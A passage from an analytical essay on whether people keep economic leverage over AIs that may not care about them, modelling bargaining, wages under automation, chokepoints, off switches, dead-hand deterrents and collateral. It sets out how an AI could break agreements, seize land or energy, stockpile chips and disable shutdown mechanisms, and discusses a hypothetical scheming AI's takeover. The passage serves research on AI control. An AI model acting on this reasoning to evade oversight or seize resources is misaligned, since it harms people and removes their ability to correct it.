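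The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities. Among the cases where the AI was highly independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people great harm, the median required alignment was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it. If the premise is false, people can rely on an AI that is far from perfectly aligned, but in most of these cases they still can't rely on one that doesn't care about them at all.

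Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with limited goals has little reason to harm people who want only consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which would make it achieve less of its goal. Suppose control accounts for a quarter of what people value, no amount of consumption could compensate for losing it, and the AI has all the bargaining power and can otherwise achieve its goal fully. Then α has to be at least 0.67 if people would use their control to correct the AI half the time, and at least 0.8 if they would always use it. These thresholds don't rise with capability, but they imply that people might receive generous pensions and still lose so much control that they would consider themselves worse off than before AI.

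### One bargain or many

In Mohseni's model, the two sides strike a bargain and then keep it. This makes the condition on leverage too generous to people if the AI can break its word. Suppose that it can, and that people find out a year later, as at the harbour. The AI gets one year of full output without leaving people anything, and κ(θ − γ) a year after that. If δ is again the AI's discount factor, it keeps the agreement only if

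x ≤ δ(1 − θ + γ).

Suppose people need a tenth of the resources, the AI's independence is 0.88, and people cannot damage it. Their leverage is 0.12, which is enough in the original model. At δ = 0.95 the limit is 0.114, which is still above the 0.1 they need, so they are safe. At δ = 0.8 the limit falls to 0.096, and the AI will break any agreement that keeps them at their baseline.

Patience raises the largest share that an AI will honour, but Mohseni also counts it as a source of bargaining power, which lowers the share that people can get the AI to agree to. A repeated game does not determine which share they end up with, because the folk theorem allows many divisions. Mohseni uses p to fix the division by assumption. Under both approaches, if people have no leverage, an AI that does not care about them gives them nothing that it could use itself.

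The model may also understate people's leverage. After the first proposition, Mohseni sets γ to zero, so the AI has the output of all the resources if bargaining fails. Yet people usually keep part of their old payoff in that case, and they would need resources to produce it. To keep half of that payoff at their pre-AI productivity, they would have to hold 38% of the resources. If a fully independent AI wanted those resources but couldn't take them, γ would be 0.38. The AI would then gain by offering people a better deal, such as 15% of the resources and the technology to make s equal to 10, which would put them above their baseline. If people could hold only 4%, no such deal would get them back to their baseline.

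In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) takes the future into account and reaches a more hopeful conclusion about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. If several AIs compete for what people produce, each has to limit what it takes, or people will move to a rival. If people can't leave, a patient AI takes only part of their output so that they keep producing. If the AI has no lasting interest in them, they can limit production to what they need to live on until it pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that don't exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

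But in each of these cases the AI wants something that people produce. Suppose people make 100 a year from their land and need to keep 40 to carry on. The AI can take 60 every year, or it can take all 100 once and work the land itself from then on.

| What the AI could make from the land each year | Lowest δ at which it leaves people there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 60 or more | none below 1 |

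The people in the last row produce exactly as much as those in the first, but they lose their land no matter how patient the AI is, because it can now get at least as much from the land without them.

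## Whether human work will keep some value to AIs

Even if AIs did every job better than people, people's work might still be useful to them, which would give the AIs a reason to leave people on their land. Employers often hire people to do things that the employers could do faster themselves. This is an example of comparative advantage, which also explains why rich countries trade with poor ones that are less productive in every industry.

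### Comparative advantage

Suppose that with an hour on one of its chips, Salib and Goldstein's prime-hunting AI can either find 100 new primes or make 5 repairs to its servers by steering a robot. A person can find 1 prime or make 1 repair in an hour.

The AI has an absolute advantage at both jobs because it gets more done in an hour. But each repair takes it a fifth of an hour of chip time, which could have yielded 20 primes, while a person gives up only 1 prime to make a repair. A party's opportunity cost is what it gives up by doing one thing instead of another, and the party with the lower opportunity cost for a job has the comparative advantage in it. People therefore have the comparative advantage in repairs. If the AI trades something that takes 8 primes' worth of chip time to produce, such as part of a vaccine formula, for a repair, it ends up 12 primes better off than if it made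 the repair itself.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues on these grounds that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. The number of chips will always be finite, and human brains and muscles don't need any. Some readers expected computing to become so cheap that this wouldn't matter. Smith replied that a richer society would also have more valuable uses for computing. In the example, a chip ten times as fast can find 1,000 primes or make 50 repairs an hour, so the AI still gives up 20 primes for each repair.

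According to Salib and Goldstein, such trade could continue however intelligent the AI became, on two conditions. The AI must be short of something that human workers hardly use, and it must always have a valuable use for more of it. Their AI meets the second condition because there are infinitely many primes. Whether it meets the first depends on what is scarce.

### When people and AIs need the same resource

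Suppose chips are plentiful but energy is scarce. Running a chip for an hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh), and a person needs 3 kWh of food, heat and other energy for each hour of work.

| Scarce resource | What the AI uses for one repair | What a person uses for one repair | AI's gain from the person's work, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.2 chip-hours, or 20 primes | none | 20 primes |
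| Energy | 0.2 kWh, or 20 primes | 3 kWh, or 300 primes | −280 primes |

When energy is scarce, the AI gains more by making its own repairs and using the person's share of the energy to find primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". It would have the same incentive to seize land if it could cover it with solar panels or data centres.

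Chips and energy might both be scarce. The 100 primes from an hour on a chip would then be due partly to the chip and partly to the energy. If energy accounts for 5 of them, the person's 3 kWh are worth 15 primes, and the AI still gains 5 by hiring the person. If energy accounts for 10, it loses 10. With these numbers, the AI gains from trade only if energy makes up less than about 7% of the value of running a chip.

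Smith accepts the exception but expects chips to remain a tighter constraint than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years (Rock's law), while energy prices have changed little. When reposting the essay in 2026, Smith described it as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use. Such limits could work as long as governments can enforce them. Smith assumes throughout the essay that people own the AIs. An AI strong enough to ignore the limits would gain the most from doing so when energy was scarcest.

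### Wages on the way to full automation

Comparative advantage explains why someone might hire people, but not how much those people would earn. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as the economy approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task up to some point in the ranking, and that point keeps moving up. People can do all the tasks, and production requires all of them.

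At first, automation raises wages because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for too few of these tasks. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of their examples, in which capital (machines, computers and buildings) is ten times as plentiful as labour. Wages and output both start at 1.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage | Output |
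|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 |

Wages peak when 82% of tasks are automated and lose about 85% of their value by 91%, so high wages don't mean that the collapse is far away. From 91% on, an additional worker adds no more to output than an additional unit of capital, so both earn the same. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse before full automation if it takes twenty years to reach, and about three years into the process if it takes five.

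In Korinek and Suh's model, if a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that machines can't do, wages collapse but start to recover around year 9, once enough new capital has made labour scarce again. The recovery depends on being able to keep adding capital. When the model includes an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks always remain for people.

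The wage is a poor measure of people's leverage, however, because it reflects what an employer would lose if one worker left. At 95% automation, the wage is at its lowest, yet production would stop if everyone went on strike, because the last 5% of tasks still need people. A smaller strike might have no effect on the owners of capital. In the model, 47% of workers could leave before the owners lost any income, since machines would take over the automated tasks those workers had been doing and output would fall only by the wages saved. At 99% automation, about 90% of workers could leave. At 100%, the wage is still 1.0, but the owners would lose nothing even if everyone went on strike.

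### Wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

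In the long run, AI does at least part of all bottleneck work, so comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of it for people. Because the number of people is roughly fixed, any bottleneck that only they worked on would hold back everything else, and at some point it becomes worthwhile to use compute for that work too. A worker is then worth exactly as much as the compute that could replace them.

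If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skill, output is

A × (Q + kH),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, k is the compute needed to replicate one worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Each worker earns A × k. No employer would pay more, since compute could do the job for that amount, and competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below it.

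Suppose A is 1, k is 3 and there are 10 workers.

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share | Income of compute owners | Their income if everyone stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 30 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,030 | 30 | 0.3% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Wages stay the same while the economy grows, so labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

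The last column shows why Restrepo concludes that if people stopped working, "we would not be missed". Output would fall only by what they had been earning.

People may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the compute. Fortune (2026) reported this finding as showing that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to automate. Such jobs might be secure, but they give workers no leverage because the work is unimportant.

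Restrepo and Smith disagree about the value of compute. Smith expects its opportunity cost to rise without limit as the economy grows. In Restrepo's basic model, output grows only because compute does, so the value of each unit of compute settles at a constant, A. In an extension where AI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising the value of compute, so wages rise too, though more slowly than output.

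### A positive wage, a living wage and a safe one

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so if their wages outside the zone were lower than before, the economy could produce more by moving them into it. An efficient economy would already have done so. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because workers in the zone would have to outbid AI for land and energy. But AI might also increase the supply of both.

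In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They point to inputs such as rare earth minerals, which workers can't easily make, and to the risk that the owners of AI gain enough political power to stop paying workers the value of what they produce.

Two online essays criticise the use of comparative advantage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any given level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks yet earn a fraction of their current wages.

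In the energy example, a person who makes a repair saves the AI 0.2 kWh, so the AI would pay up to that much. The wage is positive, but it covers less than 7% of the 3 kWh the person needs to stay alive.

Someone with a pension or a piece of land could live on that and make repairs for a little extra. But the AI could then gain 3 kWh by taking what the person lives on, and it would lose only 0.2 kWh of work. In the condition for a lasting seizure, t ≤ δ(g + c) − s, g is 0.2, s is 3 and c is zero. The right-hand side is negative at every discount factor, so the person isn't safe even if they work for nothing. Growth wouldn't change this, because if the AI learned to find twice as many primes with each kWh, both the person's work and the person's energy would be worth twice as much to it.

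Even when chips are the scarce resource, higher wages make people less safe. As in Salib and Goldstein's model of peace through trade, the gain an AI keeps after paying people discourages it from attacking. If a repair is worth 20 primes to the AI and the wage is 8, the AI would lose 12 by ending the trade. If several AIs compete for repairers and push the wage up to 19, each would lose only 1.

### Work that people want from other people

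People may always prefer to get some things from other people. Mohseni reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, believes people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo is less sure that a human touch is irreplaceable, and asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI were as skilled as the best therapists, knew each patient perfectly and never got tired.

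Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to reserve for people, such as priest and judge. If there are enough of them, wages can keep growing even when machines could do every job.

But these jobs depend on human customers. If a thousand people live by performing for one another, the prime-hunting AI loses nothing when the concerts stop. The performers also need food and energy from outside the group, and must offer the suppliers something they want in return. People with enough land or shares could keep many performers employed, but those jobs would not protect the land or shares from an AI.

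A law requiring a human judge or a human signature on contracts would make AIs need people, but only while the AIs obeyed the law. Salib and Goldstein also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer, for its own sake, that people do certain tasks. AIs would then value people's work as customers. This source of value is close to care, since it depends on what the AIs happen to want.

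Data about people has a similar limit. Companies pay to learn what their customers like, but an AI with no human customers has little use for that information. Recordings of human skills could be useful to any AI that lacked those skills, and Salib and Goldstein expect training data to remain hard to get in some fields. But people can sell a recording to an AI only once, because all its copies can then learn from it.

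### Trading with ants

A common argument is that very capable AIs wouldn't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in 2023 that people would gladly trade with ants if the two could communicate. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or agree to stay out of kitchens, and people could pay them in sugar, which is cheap. Since people and AIs can talk to each other, the comparison doesn't rule out trade between them. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, suggests reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the related idea that even an AI as far above people as people are above ants would have opportunity costs.

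Many readers of Grace's essay thought communication wasn't the main obstacle to trade. Some argued that an AI could build a machine to do any human job with fewer resources than a person uses. In the energy example, this would rule out trade however well the two sides communicate. Others pointed out that people can communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, yet breed and own them instead of bargaining with them.

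Another objection was that people might be dangerous employees. If one repair in a hundred ended in sabotage that lost the AI 5,000 primes, the expected loss per repair would be 50 primes, more than the 20 each repair saves.

Staying out of kitchens differs from cleaning pipes because the ants would be paid only to stop causing trouble. In the terms used for the harbour, the offer relies on the cost the ants can impose, c, and adds nothing to g. One reader thought people would see such an offer from intelligent ants as extortion and refuse it.

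### How much AI developers relied on people in late 2026

AI research is a useful test of how much AIs depend on people, because an AI that could improve itself without help would need people less in every other field too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Anthropic's model Claude already does most of the coding. The Next Web reported its share as 80% in June 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and an Anthropic securities filing in October put it above 90% for September.

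Anthropic measured Claude's part in its AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude led about 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. Claude itself made these ratings by studying how the company carried out about 15,000 sampled tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the results.

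The speed of Anthropic's research suggests that people still mattered a great deal. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If AI writes nearly all the code and research is still less than twice as fast, something else must be limiting it. That could be a shortage of chips or, as in Korinek and Suh's model, the tasks left to people.

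Many of those tasks involve deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

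This advantage may be shrinking. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Tests outside Anthropic found larger gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

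Some of the remaining human work would be worth nothing to an AI with its own goals. Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 conversations a week for closer checks and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers, IT之家 reports. The company and the public need this oversight, but an AI whose goal was to escape control would be better off without it.

Thompson and colleagues expect full automation to come slowly, because AI may remain more expensive than people for a long time at many tasks it can already do. They cite an analysis of computer-vision tasks that found it would pay to keep employing people for decades. Another of their examples is out of date. In October 2025 they noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, was 16%, against a human average of 62%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize,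 which runs the test.

Physical work may keep AIs dependent on people for longer. Salib and Goldstein, writing in 2026, judged people far better than AIs at most tasks that involve handling complex objects, such as folding laundry, but didn't expect the advantage to last very long. Until robots can run the whole supply chain for computing, even an AI that has no use for human ideas will need people to mine the materials, build the chip factories and keep the power stations running.

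## Leverage without labour: controlled inputs, deterrents and collateral

If AIs had no use for people's work, people might still own things that AIs need, such as chips, power stations and land. But owning these things gives people leverage only if they can keep AIs from using them, by guarding, locking or wrecking them. A chip factory that an AI could seize and run is part of the seizure value S. If the AI needed people's skills to run the factory, their leverage would come from their work.

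### Inputs that take time to replace

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit their dependence. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman thought a country's dependence was determined by how well it could find other buyers and sellers if the trade stopped. An AI that buys all its chips from people therefore depends on them very little if it could soon make its own.

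*Hosting is not capturing* (2026) describes a chokepoint as a single channel, controlled by someone else, through which an essential input must pass. If a buyer can use several channels, none of them is a chokepoint. Market share is a poor guide to a supplier's power. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), that power also depends on the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a new supplier, the buyer's stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity.

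In the next table, people supply an AI with chips worth 10 a year and stop if it breaks the agreement, at which point the AI starts building its own factory. As before, the discount factor δ is 0.95 and S is 20. The table leaves out the cost of the factory.

| The AI's position when supply stops | Years without chips | Loss, valued at the time of the breach | Largest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can never make chips | all | 190 | 8.5 |
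| Its factory takes five years, and it has no stock | 5 | 43 | 1.15 |
| Its factory takes five years, and it has three years' stock | 2 | 16 | none (−0.21) |

A chokepoint protects a much smaller claim if it lasts five years than if it is permanent, and it offers no protection if the AI has a moderate stockpile of the controlled input. The AI could build that stockpile quietly while keeping the agreement.

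It also has a reason to build the factory before any quarrel. Having its own chips from year 5 would save it about 77 in today's value if it pays people 5 a year, but only about 15 if it pays them 1 a year. People who charge less may therefore keep their chokepoint for longer.

*Hosting is not capturing* observes that states that control a chokepoint tend to resist their customers' efforts to find other suppliers. People could try the same with AIs by forbidding them to stockpile chips or build factories. People's leverage would then depend on whether anyone could enforce the ban.

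### Permits and signatures

A legal requirement for human approval gives people less leverage than control of chips, which lets them limit how many computers the AI has. At the harbour, the law might require a human harbour master to sign for every departing ship, but an unsigned ship can still sail unless pilots, insurers or the coastguard turn it away. The signature adds nothing to g, the AI's gain from people's cooperation. The AI obtains it only to avoid a penalty, so it is worth no more to the AI than the penalty the enforcer can impose.

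A law might still bind AIs after people had lost all other leverage. Mohseni points out that its enforcer would then be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Chips that stopped working without a code held by people could enforce such a law without police, but only until the AI bypassed the lock or made chips without one.

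### Who benefits from a bottleneck

Even if humans control an input that AIs can't do without, most people may gain little from it. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply the input, competition drives each group down to its disagreement point, which is what it would get with no agreement.

Suppose three fishing villages each have a deep harbour that would suit the AI equally well. Each village earned 100 a year before the AI arrived and would now earn 50 without a deal. If one asks for 80, another gains by asking for 79, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches 50. The AI pays 50 even if it would lose millions without a harbour. If the villages would instead earn 30, 50 and 80 without a deal, the one earning 30 would win the contract and get at most 50.

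The villages could avoid this by selling as a group, but each would be tempted to offer the AI a private discount, so their pact would also have to be self-enforcing. Suppliers of different inputs don't have this problem. The United States is home to many leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asian factories to make and package chips, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes. A designer can't replace a packaging plant, so either could halt production.

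In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls the computing and supply chain that an AI depends on. The elite stays above its pre-AI standard of living until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people. Everyone else depends on the AI being well aligned much earlier. Whether they share in the elite's gains depends on how the elite treats them, and the elite may not need them either. Mohseni compares this to states that raise little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Control over chips could therefore keep an AI in check while protecting only a few companies or governments.

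### How much damage is enough

People could also deter an AI by keeping the means to damage something it values. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI were certain to win, it would expect 80% from fighting, and people could still keep up to 20% in peace. If that war would destroy only 1%, people could keep up to 1%.

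A small claim therefore needs only a small deterrent. For people who contribute nothing, the condition from the repeated game becomes

c ≥ (t + (1 − δ)S)/δ.

If the claim t is 1 a year and the property is worth 20 to the AI, people have to be able to impose a loss c of about 2.1 a year, or 0.2% of the output of an AI that produces 1,000 a year.

Mohseni worries that a fixed amount of damage shrinks relative to the AI's output. Growth in output alone doesn't weaken the deterrent, since a loss of 2.1 protects the same claim whether the AI produces 1,000 a year or a million. But the AI may also get better at using what people own. If it learns to get a hundred times as much from their land, S rises to 2,000 and the loss they need to impose rises to about 106 a year. A deterrent that disables a fixed share of the AI's chips works better in this case than one that destroys a fixed amount of output,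 because each chip becomes more valuable as the AI improves.

An AI that breaks an agreement risks its whole future if people have an off switch. Some campaigners want a global system that could shut down every copy of a dangerous AI. Critics doubt that this is feasible, but Salib and Goldstein reply that a switch can deter an AI even if it only has some chance of working. Suppose an AI earns 100 a year, pays 1 of that to people, and could seize land worth 20. It would gain 40 in total by breaking the agreement but lose 1,900 if it were shut down the following year, so a switch with a 2.1% chance of working would be enough to deter it. If it earned 10,000 a year, a 0.02% chance would be enough, although a richer AI would probably also be better at defeating the switch.

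Salib and Goldstein also suggest a "dead hand" that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced AI chips. The name comes from a Cold War system for retaliating even after an attack had killed a country's leaders. Retreating armies have long burned their own crops to starve invaders, but this also starves their own people. Salib and Goldstein expect a chip dead hand to harm its users less, because most ordinary computing runs on older kinds of hardware.

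### Whether a deterrent would work when needed

That advantage could disappear as people come to live on what AIs produce. If the harbour's rent comes from an AI running on advanced chips, people who cripple chip production also cut off their own income. They may then hesitate to carry out the threat, as in the earlier example of the power supply, and the AI may count on that. An automatic trigger would remove doubt about whether the threat would be carried out, but people could no longer stop it if it went off by mistake.

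An AI has less reason to keep an agreement if people might shut it down anyway. Suppose the off switch has a 1% chance of going off by accident each year, and that an AI which survives one shutdown attempt is free of the switch for good. The peaceful future is then worth about 1,660 to the AI instead of 1,980, and the switch has to work about 19% of the time, instead of 2.1%, to deter it. Reducing false alarms can therefore do more to keep the peace than making the switch more powerful.

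Threats between countries carry a similar danger. Under one proposal, mutually assured AI malfunction, states would deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that a state might wrongly believe a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre. The state might then consider a missile strike and risk nuclear war. The paper also expects such deterrence to slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

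An AI that intends to break the agreement will try to disable the deterrent first. Salib and Goldstein compare the dead hand to a second-strike force, nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If the claim is small, the deterrent doesn't need a high chance of surviving. A switch that works half the time when intact, and has a 5% chance of surviving the AI's first move, has a 2.5% chance of working overall, which is just enough in the example without false alarms. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an extremely powerful AI might act too fast for people to do any damage. They suggest that people keep improving their defences as AIs improve, and Mohseni likewise recommends preserving the ability to inflict losses.

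*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that deterrence needs an opponent that notices threats, weighs losses and changes its behaviour, which an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to do. This seems too strong, because an AI that pursues goals over many years has to weigh what might stop it. The paper's other argument is harder to answer. Once an AI can copy itself and secure its own computing and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may no longer hurt it much.

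### Being paid to do no harm

In the repeated game, people's ability to damage the AI protects their claim as well as work of equal value does, but the two stop being equivalent once the AI can change them. If an AI pays people 1 a year and leaves them land worth 20 only because they could hurt it, it would gain up to 40 by removing the threat. It would be willing to spend any amount less than that gain on stronger defences, spare factories or a surprise attack.

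If people's claim to payment rests on their work, the AI loses by making them weaker and gains by making them more productive. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to invest in technologies such as brain-computer interfaces if these would let people do new kinds of useful work. An AI that pays only out of fear would prefer people to be fewer, poorer and less well informed. A chokepoint falls between these cases, because the AI gains from the chips that people sell but would gain more from a supply of its own.

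Threats can also spoil the trade that remains. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that making a threat shows a willingness to be very uncooperative and rules out later trade with the threatened party. Carrying out the threat makes future threats more believable. People whose work still has some value to AIs could therefore lose more by threatening those AIs than the threat would protect.

### What an AI could pledge

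An AI might voluntarily accept some risk if people would otherwise refuse to deal with it. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) contrasts commitments, which both sides make to protect an exchange, with threats, which one side makes to gain an advantage. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments.

Economists call such a pledge a hostage. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) retells Thomas Schelling's example of a kidnapper who wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to a crime, which the kidnapper could reveal if the prisoner went to the police. An AI could similarly tell people about a weakness that would let them shut it down, though it might later repair the weakness.

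In Raub's basic model, the pledge works if losing it would hurt the giver more than breaking the promise would benefit them. A young AI would find this condition hard to meet. In Mohseni's example of people who halt development, the AI produces 0.76 if they halt it. If it grows, it gets 81 by keeping a promise to share and close to 100 by breaking it. It would need to pledge something worth nearly 20, more than twenty times its current output. So an AI could secure small debts with what it owns today, but to secure a share of a much richer future, it would have to add to the pledge as it grew.

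*The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, uses a sale of rice to show why money is risky to pledge. A buyer's deposit gives the buyer a reason to accept delivery, but it also gives the seller a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. A better pledge is valuable to the giver but useless to the holder. Parisi (2017) traces this idea to Williamson's story of a besieged king who has to hand over one of his two daughters and chooses the uglier, so that the enemy is less tempted to run away with her. The prime-hunting AI from the earlier sections could pledge computers that only search for primes, in a building where people control the power.

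If the AI can copy itself, its copies would make poor hostages because it could replace them. Friedman describes how John Marshall, a twelfth-century English baron, gave his son William to King Stephen as a guarantee that he would surrender a castle if no help came within three days. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons.

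Another weakness of hostages is that the holder may have no reason to carry out the threat. Once John had broken his word, killing William would have gained Stephen nothing, and Stephen spared him. The study notes on Williamson's article also point out that the holder has to find it worthwhile to destroy or return the hostage when the time comes. People would lose little by destroying machines that only find primes, but they would still need a reason to do it, such as the hope of bringing the AI back to the agreement.

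People would also have to guard the machines they hold as collateral. An AI that became strong enough to take the machines back would no longer have anything at stake, unless people could destroy them first. Having a neutral third party hold the machines would help only if that party was beyond the AI's reach and honest with both sides.

A party's willingness to pledge collateral can also reveal what it expects to happen. In Raub's example, an employee who buys a house near a new job signals that a better offer elsewhere is unlikely. An AI that secretly expected to replace people next year would be reluctant to pledge anything for ten years, so people could take a refusal as a warning. But Raub notes that a party can lose what it pledged through bad luck as well as bad faith. Even an honest AI might refuse to pledge much if people could mistake an accident for a breach.

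### Why the pledge should come back in stages

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an AI owes people 10 a year for ten years and pledges machines worth 110 as collateral. If people return all the machines after the fifth payment, the AI saves 50 by making no more payments. If they keep all the machines until the last payment, they can then demand up to 110 to return them, and an AI that foresees this won't make the pledge.

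Returning machines worth 11 after each payment avoids both problems. The AI always has slightly more at stake than it still owes, and people can hold back at most 11 at the end. But if people have any use for the last machines, they will keep them, so the AI won't make the last payment. It then won't make the earlier payments either, by the same backward reasoning that applies to a known last year. For the agreement to hold, people therefore have to be better off without the machines, perhaps because storing them is a nuisance. Alternatively, the agreement could have no fixed end, with the AI pledging new machines as it gets old ones back.

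### Deals that have to outlast a shift in power

Several current proposals aim to make deals with AIs before the AIs become too strong. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes two hypothetical AIs whose goals differ from their developers'. The first, CoCo-Q, never gets a good enough chance to take over. Its successor, CoCo-R, can do all AI research by itself, enters service in December 2028 and eventually takes over. Redwood Research thinks a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented the takeover, because people would have learned about CoCo-Q's hidden goals or got more useful safety work from it.

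The timing helps people, since CoCo-Q would do its part while they could still check and control it. But if they promised to pay later, CoCo-Q would be the one with nothing left to offer when payment came due. People might keep the money, and CoCo-Q couldn't sue because AIs aren't legal persons. An immediate payment that people couldn't take back would be more convincing. Such a deal would get CoCo-Q's help with a dangerous successor, but CoCo-R would have no reason to honour it.

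A pension or a share of future wealth has to bind the stronger party after the shift. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches deals of this kind among people and states. For example, the United States and China might agree, before either knows which of them will dominate, to share future resources. Enforcement would rely on "a system of iterated growth", on AI tools the parties could use to bind themselves, and on third parties. If each side had to keep the deal in one round before it could grow in the next, the stronger side would never receive its whole gain at once. This resembles returning collateral in stages, and it works only while someone can still stop the next round.

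Ordinary courts may not enforce even deals between people. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that common law typically doesn't enforce contracts over future income, so some agreements would need AIs to arbitrate and enforce them.

Mohseni adds that any device for binding an AI has to hold against an AI that may one day outthink whoever enforces it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues against relying on an AI's honour, because human honour is an unusual product of evolution. Keeping promises is useful among people, but an AI could get the same benefits by calculating when a promise was worth keeping, without feeling bound by a promise to someone who could do nothing more for it.

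## Whether other AIs would enforce human claims

If AIs trade with one another, people with no leverage of their own might still receive what the AIs owe them. Suppose one AI runs a harbour and another runs the ships that use it. Each gains 10 a year from trading with the other, and each owes the harbour's retired owners 1 a year. The owners can neither help nor harm either AI.

Now suppose that if either AI misses a payment, both stop trading for good. An AI that always pays gets 9 a year, which is worth 9/(1 − δ) in total. An AI that stops paying gets 10 once and then nothing. It therefore pays if

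9 ≥ 10(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.1. Even a very impatient AI would pay. The threat is credible, because neither AI can trade alone.

This is third-party enforcement, in which someone other than the victim punishes the breach. The earlier proof about people with zero leverage doesn't rule it out, because that proof covers an AI that can get its best payoff whatever anyone else does. Here, each AI gets nothing if the other refuses to trade. If an AI that broke the agreement could also take land worth 20, the largest claim it would honour at δ = 0.95 is 8.5 a year. This is the same limit as when people did work worth 10 themselves, because trade between the AIs has replaced people's contribution.

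However, the same threat could enforce almost any rule, even an arbitrary one such as requiring both AIs to paint their cranes blue. The folk theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a rule that favours retired harbour owners.

### What the AIs could agree between themselves

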